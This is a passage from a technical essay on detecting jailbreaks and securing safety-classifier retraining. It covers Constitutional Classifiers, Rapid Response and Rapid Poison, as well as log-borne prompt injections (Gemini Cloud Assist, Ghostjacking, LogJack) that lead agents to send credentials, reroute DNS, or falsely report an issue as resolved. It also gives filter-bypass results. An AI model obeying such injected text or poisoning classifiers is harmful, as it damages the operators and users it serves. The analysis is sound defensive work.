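3. The system combines the reusable part with ten known harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small chatbot. The researchers chose questions that chatbots refuse when someone asks them plainly.
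4. The system counts the kinds of harm in the ten answers. If there are at least five, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

Sometimes the chatbot ignores the new question and keeps answering the original one. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they show only one kind of harm. Because the system counts kinds of harm, it avoids the common error of labeling such a prompt a general-purpose jailbreak.

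Active monitoring needs no training and no labelled attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and missed 4.1%. (The 4.1% is misprinted as the true positive rate, the share of attacks caught, in one sentence of the paper's introduction.) It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because its first step discards those that failed.

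Active monitoring was clearly worse than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks, but it caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks in the main dataset that the self-trained detector missed.

Active monitoring is compatible with a write-only log because it needs only the current prompt, the chatbot's answer and a fixed list of questions. The system has to read logged data back only if it trains on the monitoring results. The researchers think active monitoring's false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining and suggest giving the results to human analysts instead.

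They also tried using it to automatically overrule the self-trained detector's "harmless" verdicts. This raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. With 100 attacks and 9,900 harmless prompts a day, that would mean about ten more false alarms every day and one more caught attack every ten days. Most services would do better to send these results to an analyst's queue.

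### Detectors trained on generated attacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown how well a detector can work without training on its users' prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what users may and may not ask for. A language model without safety training wrote examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Software then translated and reworded the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To teach the classifiers what ordinary prompts look like, they used material from contractors, not production traffic.

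The tests used chemical-weapons questions, including 5,681 jailbreak attempts with techniques absent from the classifiers' training transformations. With the classifiers, Claude blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%.

The 95% isn't comparable to the 99.7% that Piet and colleagues' detector caught, because Sharma and colleagues wrote attacks to get past safeguards and counted harmful answers, while Piet and colleagues replayed popular templates and counted wrong labels. Neither paper tests both approaches on the same timeline, the comparison an operator would most want.

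Sharma and colleagues still used records of real conversations for purposes other than training, which a write-only design permits. They set the classifiers' thresholds partly on WildChat and measured the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot service. An earlier prototype had held up against an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers needed a sample of real prompts to know how impractical it was.

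*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the first classifiers, which further testing had shown to miss two kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. The new system evaluates the answer together with the prompt. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute.

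Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which would have been a single technique that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the last figure as an 87% drop in refusals from the original 0.38%. That baseline makes the new system look better, because Cunningham and colleagues also built a version of the older design that refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Measured against that version, refusals fell by a little under a third. Robustness improved more, as the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters.

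### What generated data leaves out

Generated attacks reflect what their designers know about attacking. The first classifiers were trained on many transformations of known techniques, but testers still found two general ways around them. Deliberate testing uncovered both, so discovering a new kind of attack doesn't always require a log of real attacks.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the successor, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An operator who had relied on the programme alone would have been overconfident in that version. The same applies to the first generation. Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak in their programme, but Anthropic later mentioned a bug bounty in which one person or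 team found one.

What ordinary users will ask is at least as hard to predict as what attackers will. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to allow harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic said it would still generally trigger on harmful content and on research with dangerous uses, but gave no false negative rate, so it isn't clear whether the change let more attacks through.

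This resembles the release process in the write-only design and is much slower than a weekly loop. Each new safeguard can start the process again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that another new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic doesn't treat generated data as sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers. In June 2026, SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over several requests, and partly to reduce false positives. Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for purposes other than safety, which would still allow it to train a safety classifier on the data.

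Some customers won't share their logs at all. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use the model without any data retention. A vendor that keeps no prompts from a customer can't retrain on them, so for that customer's traffic it has to rely on generated attacks, paid testers and whatever it learns elsewhere.

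## Rapid Response: how collected jailbreaks can poison the next classifier

Retraining a detector on its own verdicts can't teach it to catch a jailbreak it missed, because its log labels that jailbreak harmless. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for these cases. The operator finds out by other means that a jailbreak worked, has a language model write many variants of it, and retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic included the method in its safeguards in 2025. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who submits a specially altered jailbreak can influence what a classifier retrained this way learns.

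### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, perhaps because a thorough check is too slow to run during the conversation. The method then has three steps:

1. The operator collects a jailbreak that got through.
2. A second language model, the variant writer, summarises the technique and applies it to other harmful requests.
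3. The operator labels the variants as attacks, adds ordinary prompts labelled harmless, and retrains the classifier on both.

The label on the collected jailbreak is fairly reliable because it comes from what the chatbot did, but the labels on the variants rest on the assumption that the variant writer produced real variants of that jailbreak.

In the original tests, the researchers protected GPT-4o and two small open models with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, and the variant writer's target was 1,000 variants of each kind. Retraining cut the share of attempts that got a harmful answer by a factor of more than 240 for new jailbreaks of the same kinds, and more than 15 for modified versions, such as a request encoded in a different cipher. The models are old now, so the exact gains are mainly of historical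 interest.

When the researchers retrained the classifier on copies of the single example, 12% of attempts still succeeded, averaged over the original and modified kinds. Retraining on 1,000 variants per kind reduced that to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues tried four other uses of the variants. They had a model turn the variants into text patterns, trained a simple classifier on their embeddings, showed the existing classifier the five most similar examples beside each new prompt, and wrote a protective suffix to add to users' prompts. The text patterns did well on new jailbreaks of the same kinds but much worse on modified ones. Retraining gave the best overall protection and barely increased refusals of ordinary prompts, partly because the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

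They also warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it, and called for more research on the possibility.

### What Anthropic has published about its own use

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, whose classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic planned to rank newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks. The report lists writing variants of these jailbreaks as one way to do this, citing Peng and colleagues.

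Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from outside testers, which the company split by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days. This is better evidence than the original benchmark because people wrote the attacks and the classifier was tested on later ones. But all the prompts came from one testing programme, so the later half may have contained many attacks similar to the earlier ones.

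Anthropic collects jailbreaks through a bug bounty, monitoring of past conversations, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. In 2026, it also invited security researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for review, and in a risk report it still listed rapid response among its measures for models with this level of protection.

These routes differ in how much the operator knows about the sender. Researchers had to apply to join the 2025 bounty, whereas monitoring can pick up a prompt from anyone with an account. Only monitoring involves reading back a log in the strict sense, but a bounty report is equally attacker-controlled, because an outsider wrote the jailbreak in it.

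### Poisoning the training set through real jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues attacked a version of Rapid Response that they ran themselves, not Anthropic's production system. The detector was Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. They trained it on 3,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat and 3,000 jailbreak variants. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants from 900 collected jailbreaks, 300 from each of three attack methods. The lead author lists affiliations with Princeton and Anthropic. Before publishing, the researchers informed organisations they thought the findings might affect.

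The attacker could alter some of the 300 jailbreaks from one method, but not the ordinary prompts, the labels or the training procedure. An altered jailbreak also had to remain harmful, since the operator would otherwise have no reason to collect it.

The attack is a prompt injection aimed at the variant writer. The altered jailbreak contains instructions that stay inactive when the operator checks whether it is real, but take effect when the variant writer reads it. The variant writer then produces harmless prompts on a subject the attacker chose instead of new jailbreaks. The system labels everything the variant writer produces as an attack, so the harmless prompts enter the training set with the wrong label, and the attacker gets around the "label limit" without changing any labels directly.

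With about 1% of the training set poisoned, the retrained classifier flagged these shares of harmless prompts:

| Target of the poisoning | Prompts with the target feature | Other harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Format: multiple choice, JSON, HTML or YAML | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| Format: plain text | 91% | 0–2% |
| Subject: professional law | 98% | 4.7% on average across all five subject attacks |
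| Subject: econometrics | 96% | as above |
| Subject: international law | 75% | as above |
| Subject: machine learning | 73% | as above |
| Subject: high school biology | 47% | as above |
| Name: ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of prompts mentioning Claude |

The original Llama Guard 4 and a version retrained on clean variants both flagged at most a negligible share of the format and subject prompts, so the false positives came from the poisoning rather than from retraining itself.

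The format results are the most striking because a question's format doesn't indicate whether it is harmful. The classifier had learned to treat the targeted format as a sign of a jailbreak. The attacker's examples came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but the classifier also flagged 85% to 100% of questions from a different, harder collection when they were in that format.

A broader attack, aimed at all ordinary prompts, was weaker. In the detailed results, poisoning 5% of the training set made the classifier flag 39% to 50% of these prompts, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after clean retraining. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 88% from 1% poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with those results. An attack aimed at coding prompts caused the classifier to flag 100% of them without affecting general prompts.

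Huang and colleagues also report that poisoned jailbreaks could make the classifier miss real attacks, with false negative rates of up to 96%.

Most of the increase in false positives depended on taking over the variant writer. When the researchers included a name in the jailbreaks without injecting instructions, the classifier flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless prompts containing that name. These false positives still inconvenience the people who send such prompts, and a defence against prompt injection would not prevent them.

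### How much one submission can change

Let R be the number of collected jailbreaks of one kind and S the number of variants the operator wants from them. Each submission then produces S/R variants on average. With 300 jailbreaks and 1,000 variants, that is

1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.3.

One percent of 6,000 samples is 60. The software spreads the work evenly, so it makes three or four variants from each submission. At an average of 3.3, the attacker needs about 18 submissions. These would give 54 samples (0.9% of the set) at three variants each, or 72 (1.2%) at four. These are upper limits, because the injection doesn't succeed every time.

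At these settings, writing variants amplifies everyone's submissions equally, although the paper describes it as an amplifier for the attacker. The attacker's 18 submissions are 2% of the 900 collected jailbreaks, and the 60 poisoned samples are 2% of the 3,000 variants. At this stage, the attacker gains the ability to choose the content but not a larger share of the samples.

The multiplication becomes dangerous when the operator has few examples. If the number of variants stays at 1,000 per kind and the training set at 6,000, the numbers are:

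| Collected jailbreaks of one kind | Variants per submission | Share of the training set from one submission | Submissions needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.06% | 18 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 16 | 63 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 16.7% | 1 |

Rapid Response was designed for the case in the bottom row, where the operator reacts to a new kind of jailbreak after seeing it once. Huang and colleagues write that one crafted input can expand into "hundreds" of poisoned examples. In their own experiment the number was three or four, but "hundreds" would be right for an operator who retrains on ten examples or fewer. An attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak and poisons the first copy would have far more influence than one whose poisoned copy is collected along with 300 others.

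### Screening submissions and hardening the variant writer

Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak doesn't filter out the poisoned ones. A language model judged 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. The worms that misled Polygraph were also real attacks, so a similar check wouldn't have excluded them.

A more specific check is to have another language model look for injected instructions before the variant writer sees the submission. Huang and colleagues tested such a screen on 300 clean jailbreaks and 18 submissions from each of seven versions of their attack. The screen missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones.

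Of 18 poisoned submissions, the number that pass is on average

18 × 0.103 ≈ 1.9.

Those two would produce about six samples, or 0.1% of the training set. To get 18 past the screen again, the attacker would have to send

18 / 0.103 ≈ 175.

The average combines versions of the attack with very different miss rates. The screen missed 24.1% of the submissions that targeted coding prompts, so an attacker targeting those prompts would need only about 75 submissions.

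A program can easily send 175 jailbreaks, but the screen would flag about 157 of them. An operator who is used to 11 flags among 300 submissions should notice the increase, so the screen is more useful if someone watches its rejections than if it silently discards them. The attacker may also not need the full dose. The study's main results start at 1%, so they don't show that 0.1% is harmless.

The researchers also had the screen try to remove the injected text and keep the rest. Of the submissions it had correctly flagged, it deleted 35% entirely and left remnants of the injection in 56%. An operator would do better to drop flagged submissions or pass them to a person. Dropping them would lose 3.8% of the clean submissions. That matters little when there are hundreds, but human review is safer when a submission may be the only example of a new kind of jailbreak.

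Replacing the model that wrote the variants worked better. Huang and colleagues switched to Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%.

That result covers one subject and injections with fixed wording. The researchers expect an attacker who adapts to the model to do much better, and cite other work that has broken SecAlign. They also report only false positives for this comparison, so their results don't show how well the resulting classifier catches jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues found that going from their weakest variant writer to their strongest lowered the success rate of attacks by about 40%, so a poor writer weakens the defense. But they got their main results with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A hardened model of the same size may well be good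 enough, and using one seems an easy decision.

### Gates between the log and the training set

An operator who wants to keep reading back recorded attacks can also check the variant writer's output and the retrained classifier's behavior. Huang and colleagues discuss some of these checks as mitigations but did not test them, so the evidence is indirect.

**Human labels.** The attack on harmless prompts succeeds because nobody reads the variants. A person would immediately see that an ordinary law question is not a jailbreak. At 20 seconds each, reading all 1,000 variants of one kind takes about five and a half hours, but a sample may be enough. With 18 poisoned submissions, about 60 of the 1,000 variants are wrong, and a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the screen has already reduced the number of wrong variants to six, the chance falls to 26%, and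 the reviewer would have to read nearly 400 to get back to 95%.

Retraining on human labels every two months was nearly enough in JailbreaksOverTime, but those attacks changed slowly. Rapid Response is for attacks that change quickly.

A language model could first discard variants that aren't harmful. It recognised 90% of the clean jailbreaks, which suggests it would also discard about a tenth of the good variants, but the operator could generate more to replace them. Huang and colleagues worry that a strict filter would reduce the variety that makes variants useful. Both the filter and the human reviewer would miss the weaker attack, which uses no injection, because every variant is a real jailbreak that also mentions the attacker's chosen name.

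If the operator accepts at most three jailbreaks per source for each retraining, an attacker needs six accounts to place 18 submissions and 59 to place 175. This limit helps a bounty programme with vetted members more than it helps automatic monitoring of a free service.

When examples are scarce, one submission can supply a sixth of the training set, even if the operator caps submissions. The operator should therefore also cap each source's share of the variants, at least until a second, unrelated source reports the same technique. This weakens protection in the first days, because the classifier gets fewer variants.

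The cap has to be very low. A 1% share was enough to make Llama Guard 4 reject nearly every question about professional law, though it would barely move a running mean. An operator can't know whether a particular cap is low enough without testing it.

**Fixed tests on narrow topics** can reveal poisoning that general traffic hides. In one of the name experiments, the poisoned classifier flagged over 97% of the harmless prompts with the targeted name and under 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Adjusting the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate constant, as Peng and colleagues did, would not reveal this problem. If 10 of the 9,900 harmless prompts in the earlier example are about law and the classifier starts flagging all of them, the false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

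Anthropic's experience shows that testing a narrow subject can reveal problems even when nobody has attacked the system. After the company trained a classifier on variants of jailbreaks, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions, which it could see because it had a test for that subject. Anthropic attributed the increase to more blocking of general biology and expected that extra harmless examples would largely fix it.

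The tests can be small. In the subject experiments, poisoning made the classifier flag at least 47% of the prompts on a subject. At that rate, the chance that ten test prompts all pass is about 0.2%, and testing 200 subjects would take 2,000 prompts. The attack that doesn't use injection needs more prompts per subject, because ten would expose it only about half the time.

No list can include every company or product that an attacker might target. The team can partly make up for this by looking for words and formats that are much more common in the new attack samples than in the harmless ones, then adding each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the classifier's verdict changes. The fixed tests should come from outside the log, so that an attacker can't poison the samples and the tests together.

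When a test result gets worse, the team has to find the samples responsible so it can reject them. Retraining without one submission at a time may hardly change the result, because removing one of 18 poisoned submissions leaves 17 in place. It is also slow, since 300 retrainings at 35 minutes per classifier take 175 hours of machine time. Removing everything from one source at a time is quicker and more likely to show a difference, unless the attacker has used many accounts.

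The team will often have to reject a whole batch and keep the old classifier while people review the batch. An attacker could poison every batch to block updates, which leaves the service exposed to the newest jailbreaks. Training and testing the classifier on each kind of jailbreak separately limits the damage, because a bad batch of one kind doesn't delay updates for the others.

In a staged release, the new classifier can first run beside the old one on live prompts without blocking anything. If it has learned to reject law questions, the two classifiers will disagree on nearly all of the ten that arrive that day, and a reviewer should see the pattern. This check will miss a wrongly learned feature that is rare in that day's prompts. The delay is acceptable where deployment already takes days, as Anthropic says it sometimes does.

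If a problem appears later, the operator can return to the previous release, but this only helps until the next retraining unless someone also removes the bad samples from the training set. The system must therefore record which submission each variant came from, just as an attack store must record the source of each entry.

With all these gates in place, the procedure is close to the write-only design's release process, except that the variant writer still reads attackers' text. The variant writer should therefore have access only to the submission it is processing and a place to write its output.

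### Can a detector adapt quickly and still resist poisoning?

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response systems "cannot simultaneously achieve" fast adaptation, strong generalisation that preserves usefulness, and robustness to manipulated training data. If they are right, the gates can only move the weakness elsewhere.

*Rapid Poison* shows that a pipeline with almost no checks is easy to poison, but its experiments don't establish the stronger claim. Unlike the research on worm signatures, it doesn't prove any lower bounds. Its test with SecAlign is a partial counterexample to that claim, since changing one component removed the false positives without adding a human step that would slow the process. But the attack used fixed wording, so the test doesn't refute the claim.

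Rapid Response is useful because training a classifier on one jailbreak changes how it classifies thousands of prompts it wasn't trained on. This also lets whoever writes that jailbreak influence how those prompts are classified. An operator can't remove this influence without giving up most of the method's benefit. The operator's only option is to check which classifications changed before the new classifier starts blocking people.

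Anthropic takes two or three hours to build and evaluate a new classifier. Reading every variant of one kind of jailbreak to check it adds about a working day for one person, or an hour or so for a small team. This delay is minor if the target is to respond within days to weeks, but it would be serious for a service that wanted to respond within minutes. For such a service, temporarily blocking the account that sent the jailbreak makes more sense than retraining.

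The conflict also depends on outsiders supplying the examples, which may be becoming less necessary. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system for finding jailbreaks matched or beat the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons on the company's biological-weapons classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. This is Anthropic's own account of results in one narrow field, and a fuller description is still to come. If the result holds up, an operator could train mainly on attacks that its own system found and use outside submissions to test that system. Any submission the system had failed to anticipate would show the team what to improve, without its text having to enter the training set.

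## Gemini Cloud Assist, Ghostjacking and LogJack: AI agents that read logs and act

The injections in *Rapid Poison* affected users only after the operator had retrained a classifier. An attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining if an AI agent reads the log. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, such as a database query or a command line. Unlike a model that only labels or summarises alerts, an agent can change a system by following a recommendation in a log entry.

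Engineers use such agents to find out why a service is failing and to fix it. The agents have to read logs to do this, so they can't work with a write-only log. A company that wants such an agent has to accept a read-back path and decide how much damage an attacker could do through it.

### A phishing link in a log explanation

Gemini Cloud Assist is Google's assistant for customers of its cloud services, and one of its features explains log entries in plain language. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how the security company's researchers attacked this feature, using a mock victim:

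1. They sent a web request to a small program that the victim ran on Google's cloud. The User-Agent header contained an injection. They needed no account.
2. Google's logging service recorded the header.
3. Playing the victim, they opened the log and asked the assistant about it.
4. The assistant followed the injected text and put a link in its explanation. The link led to a phishing page that imitated Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*.

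The victim could trigger the attack by pressing the button that explains a log entry, or by asking which program had run most recently, since the assistant would then search the logs. The screen showed a shortened version of what the assistant had read, so the victim had to expand it to see the injected text.

The header had its own field in the log entry, but the researchers included punctuation that made the field appear to end early. Text that looks like the end of a field may mislead a language model, which doesn't parse fields by strict rules.

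Tenable also proposed a more serious attack, in which the assistant would look up the customer's badly configured permissions and put the results in a link. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker would receive the results. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because the assistant could already query that information, but didn't report carrying out the attack.

Tenable told Google about the problem in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, which rates the risk as medium, the assistant's log summaries now show addresses as plain text instead of clickable links, so a user can see where an address leads and has to copy it to go there. This makes phishing harder, but the assistant still reads the header and could pass on false advice from it.

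### How a blocked request rerouted a website

In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet presented a group of attacks called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference. One of them used Cloudflare, whose services include a website firewall. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration with Cursor, a coding agent with one connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another for changing Cloudflare's settings.

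The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. The request's User-Agent header contains text disguised as a security scanner's report of a problem with the website's DNS settings, which determine where a company's web traffic and email go. The firewall blocks the request and logs the header word for word. When an analyst later asks the agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the reported problem as real and changes the settings, sending traffic to the attacker. The agent then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

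The firewall correctly blocked a hostile request to the website, but the attacker's target was the agent that reads the list of blocked requests. If the firewall had let the request through, the injection would not have been in that list, and the agent might never have read it when answering the analyst's question. A false negative would therefore have been safer here than a correct verdict, and a more sensitive firewall would only make the injection more likely to reach the agent.

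The other two attacks used Datadog and Sentry, services that collect error reports from software. Websites often include a key for these services in their public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report. In the Datadog demonstration, an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, and the agent ran a command from a false alert and sent cloud credentials to the attacker.

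Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes Sentry's key as a "write-only credential". Sentry's arrangement reverses the write-only design, because outsiders hold the credential and an agent reads what they write.

In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's agent, Seer, read the false report and included the attacker's suggested fix in its analysis. A coding agent then ran the fix because it appeared to be Seer's finding. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, Seer's analysis would have dropped to the integrity level of the report, and the coding agent would have had no more reason to act on it than on a stranger's message.

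### The evidence for Ghostjacking

Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which SC Media reports was using the Sonnet 4.6 model. These are laboratory results from a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents, and the press reports don't give the number of trials. If Tenet ran only ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even a 56% success rate would be serious, because an attacker can send the request again.

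The claims about exposure are weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It also reports that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company using either service is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the records and can act on them. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up. Six of these were confirmed Fortune 500 companies, about 1% of the list.

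Some evidence for an earlier version of the Sentry attack, which Tenet called Agentjacking, comes from outside the laboratory. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet claimed a success rate of 85% across several popular agents.

Tenet told Sentry about that attack on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. Tenet says it also informed Cloudflare and Datadog, and that everything fixable was fixed before the conference. It says the platforms acknowledge that they can't fix the underlying problem themselves, but SC Media reports this only in Tenet's words. The position is plausible, because a logging service has to record what arrives and doesn't control what a customer's agent does with it. It also suits Tenet, which recommends controls on the agent.

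### LogJack's controlled comparison

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026), an independent researcher, compared eight models under the same conditions. Shah wrote 32 log entries with injected commands and ten harmless entries, and stored them in real AWS services among realistic log text. The commands included ones to grant extra permissions, copy data or run a program from the attacker's server.

Each model acted as a debugging agent with three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Shah ran each attack entry five times per model under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per model per set. The standard set allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. The second told it to report its findings and not apply any fixes, and the third told it to apply fixes directly.

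The first three columns of results are for the standard instructions:

| Model | Ran the injected command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Recognised the injection | Ran it verbatim when told not to apply fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
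| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so the high rates in the upper rows are weak evidence about the newest models. How the injected text was disguised mattered a great deal. GPT-4o resisted an entry with an obvious attack marker in all five trials, but in all five trials with another entry it ran a command presented as a step from a company procedure. Devstral ran the same command, and its output gave as the reason that the log documented the solution.

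Some models ran dangerous commands even when the log entries were harmless. Llama did so in 44% of trials with harmless entries, some of which described fixes that someone had already applied. Opus did so in 18%, slightly more than its 15.6% with attack entries, so many of the dangerous commands it ran in the attack trials may have been unrelated to the injections. Sonnet ran none with harmless entries, which suggests that the attacks did affect it, even though it never ran an injected command verbatim.

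Telling the agent not to apply fixes cut the rate to zero for four models and below 2% for three others. It also stopped every model from running dangerous commands on harmless entries. Tenet, by contrast, reported that agents ran its commands even when told to ignore untrusted data. The difference makes sense, because an agent has to work out which data is untrusted before it can ignore it, but it can avoid making changes without judging the text. Llama's 30%, however, shows that a model may not follow such an instruction.

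### Zero in one test and nine in ten in another

Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command verbatim in *LogJack*, while Tenet reports hijacking it nine times out of ten, and both results can be correct.

Shah's measure counts only the first dangerous command in each trial, and only if it exactly matches the injected one. The software ended each trial after that command, so the results don't show whether Sonnet would have gone on to run the attacker's command in the 31 trials where it ran a dangerous command of its own. In Tenet's demonstration, the attack succeeded if any command changed the domain's settings.

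The sample is also smaller than 160 trials suggests. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet, which treats all the trials as independent. But the five trials with one entry may well have the same outcome, as they did for GPT-4o. If they always agreed, there would be only 32 independent results, and the upper limit would be

1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 10.9%.

Neither interval applies to text that Shah didn't write. Tenet also described an experiment in which one AI session revised an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. The press reports don't connect this experiment to the Cloudflare result, but it shows how an attacker can develop attacks outside a fixed set of entries. A low score in *LogJack* is a reason to prefer one model to another, but it doesn't justify giving that model control of a company's DNS.

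### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Shah concludes that detection and resistance are "distinct capabilities". The main evidence is that, in 160 trials per model, Sonnet recognised the injection in 115 and ran dangerous commands in 31, while Opus recognised it in 128 and ran dangerous commands in 25. These totals don't prove the point, because they add up to less than 160 for each model (146 for Sonnet and 153 for Opus). Each model could therefore have missed the attack in every trial where it ran dangerous commands.

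Other results support the conclusion better. In 45 trials, Sonnet failed to recognise the injection but still didn't run the injected command verbatim, so it can resist an attack without identifying it. Opus recognised more attacks than Sonnet but also ran more injected commands.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest example of the opposite case. It flagged a log entry as suspicious and removed a web address to which the entry's command would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the production system.

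This is probably because recognising an attack doesn't give the agent another way to do its task. It still has to fix a fault, and the log is its main evidence of what went wrong. After rejecting one suspicious sentence, it may go on investigating a problem the attacker invented. An operator could avoid this by having the agent stop and hand the case to a person whenever it suspects an injection. In *LogJack*, however, that rule would not have stopped six of the eight models in at least 79% of the attack trials.

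### Why filters missed text in log entries

Shah also put the log entries through four filters designed to catch prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, the one with the most obvious wording, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from Protect AI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless entry. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails had no score because it doesn't inspect the tool results that carry the log text to the model.

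The filters did flag the same attacks when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error messages make an injected command look like routine operations, whereas the classifiers were trained on more direct attacks. The comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a short attack is harder to find in a longer harmless text. Either way, a filter that receives each attacker-controlled field separately would be worth testing.

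Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google replied that bypasses of safety filters were out of scope, no matter how serious.

Separating the fields may not help if the text doesn't resemble an instruction. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used false explanations of errors to mislead agents that manage computer systems. They sent faulty requests to an application, each with text that gave a plausible cause for the resulting error and recommended a harmful fix, such as downgrading to a software version with a known vulnerability. The large number of errors also set off the alert that started the agent.

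In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents proposed the attacker's fix about 90% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections in the set-up most favourable to the attacker, and none worked. The false explanations got past Prompt Shield and two other detectors. They are mostly false statements about a server, so a filter that looks for commands aimed at the model can detect little in them.

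### Hiding the fields that attackers fill

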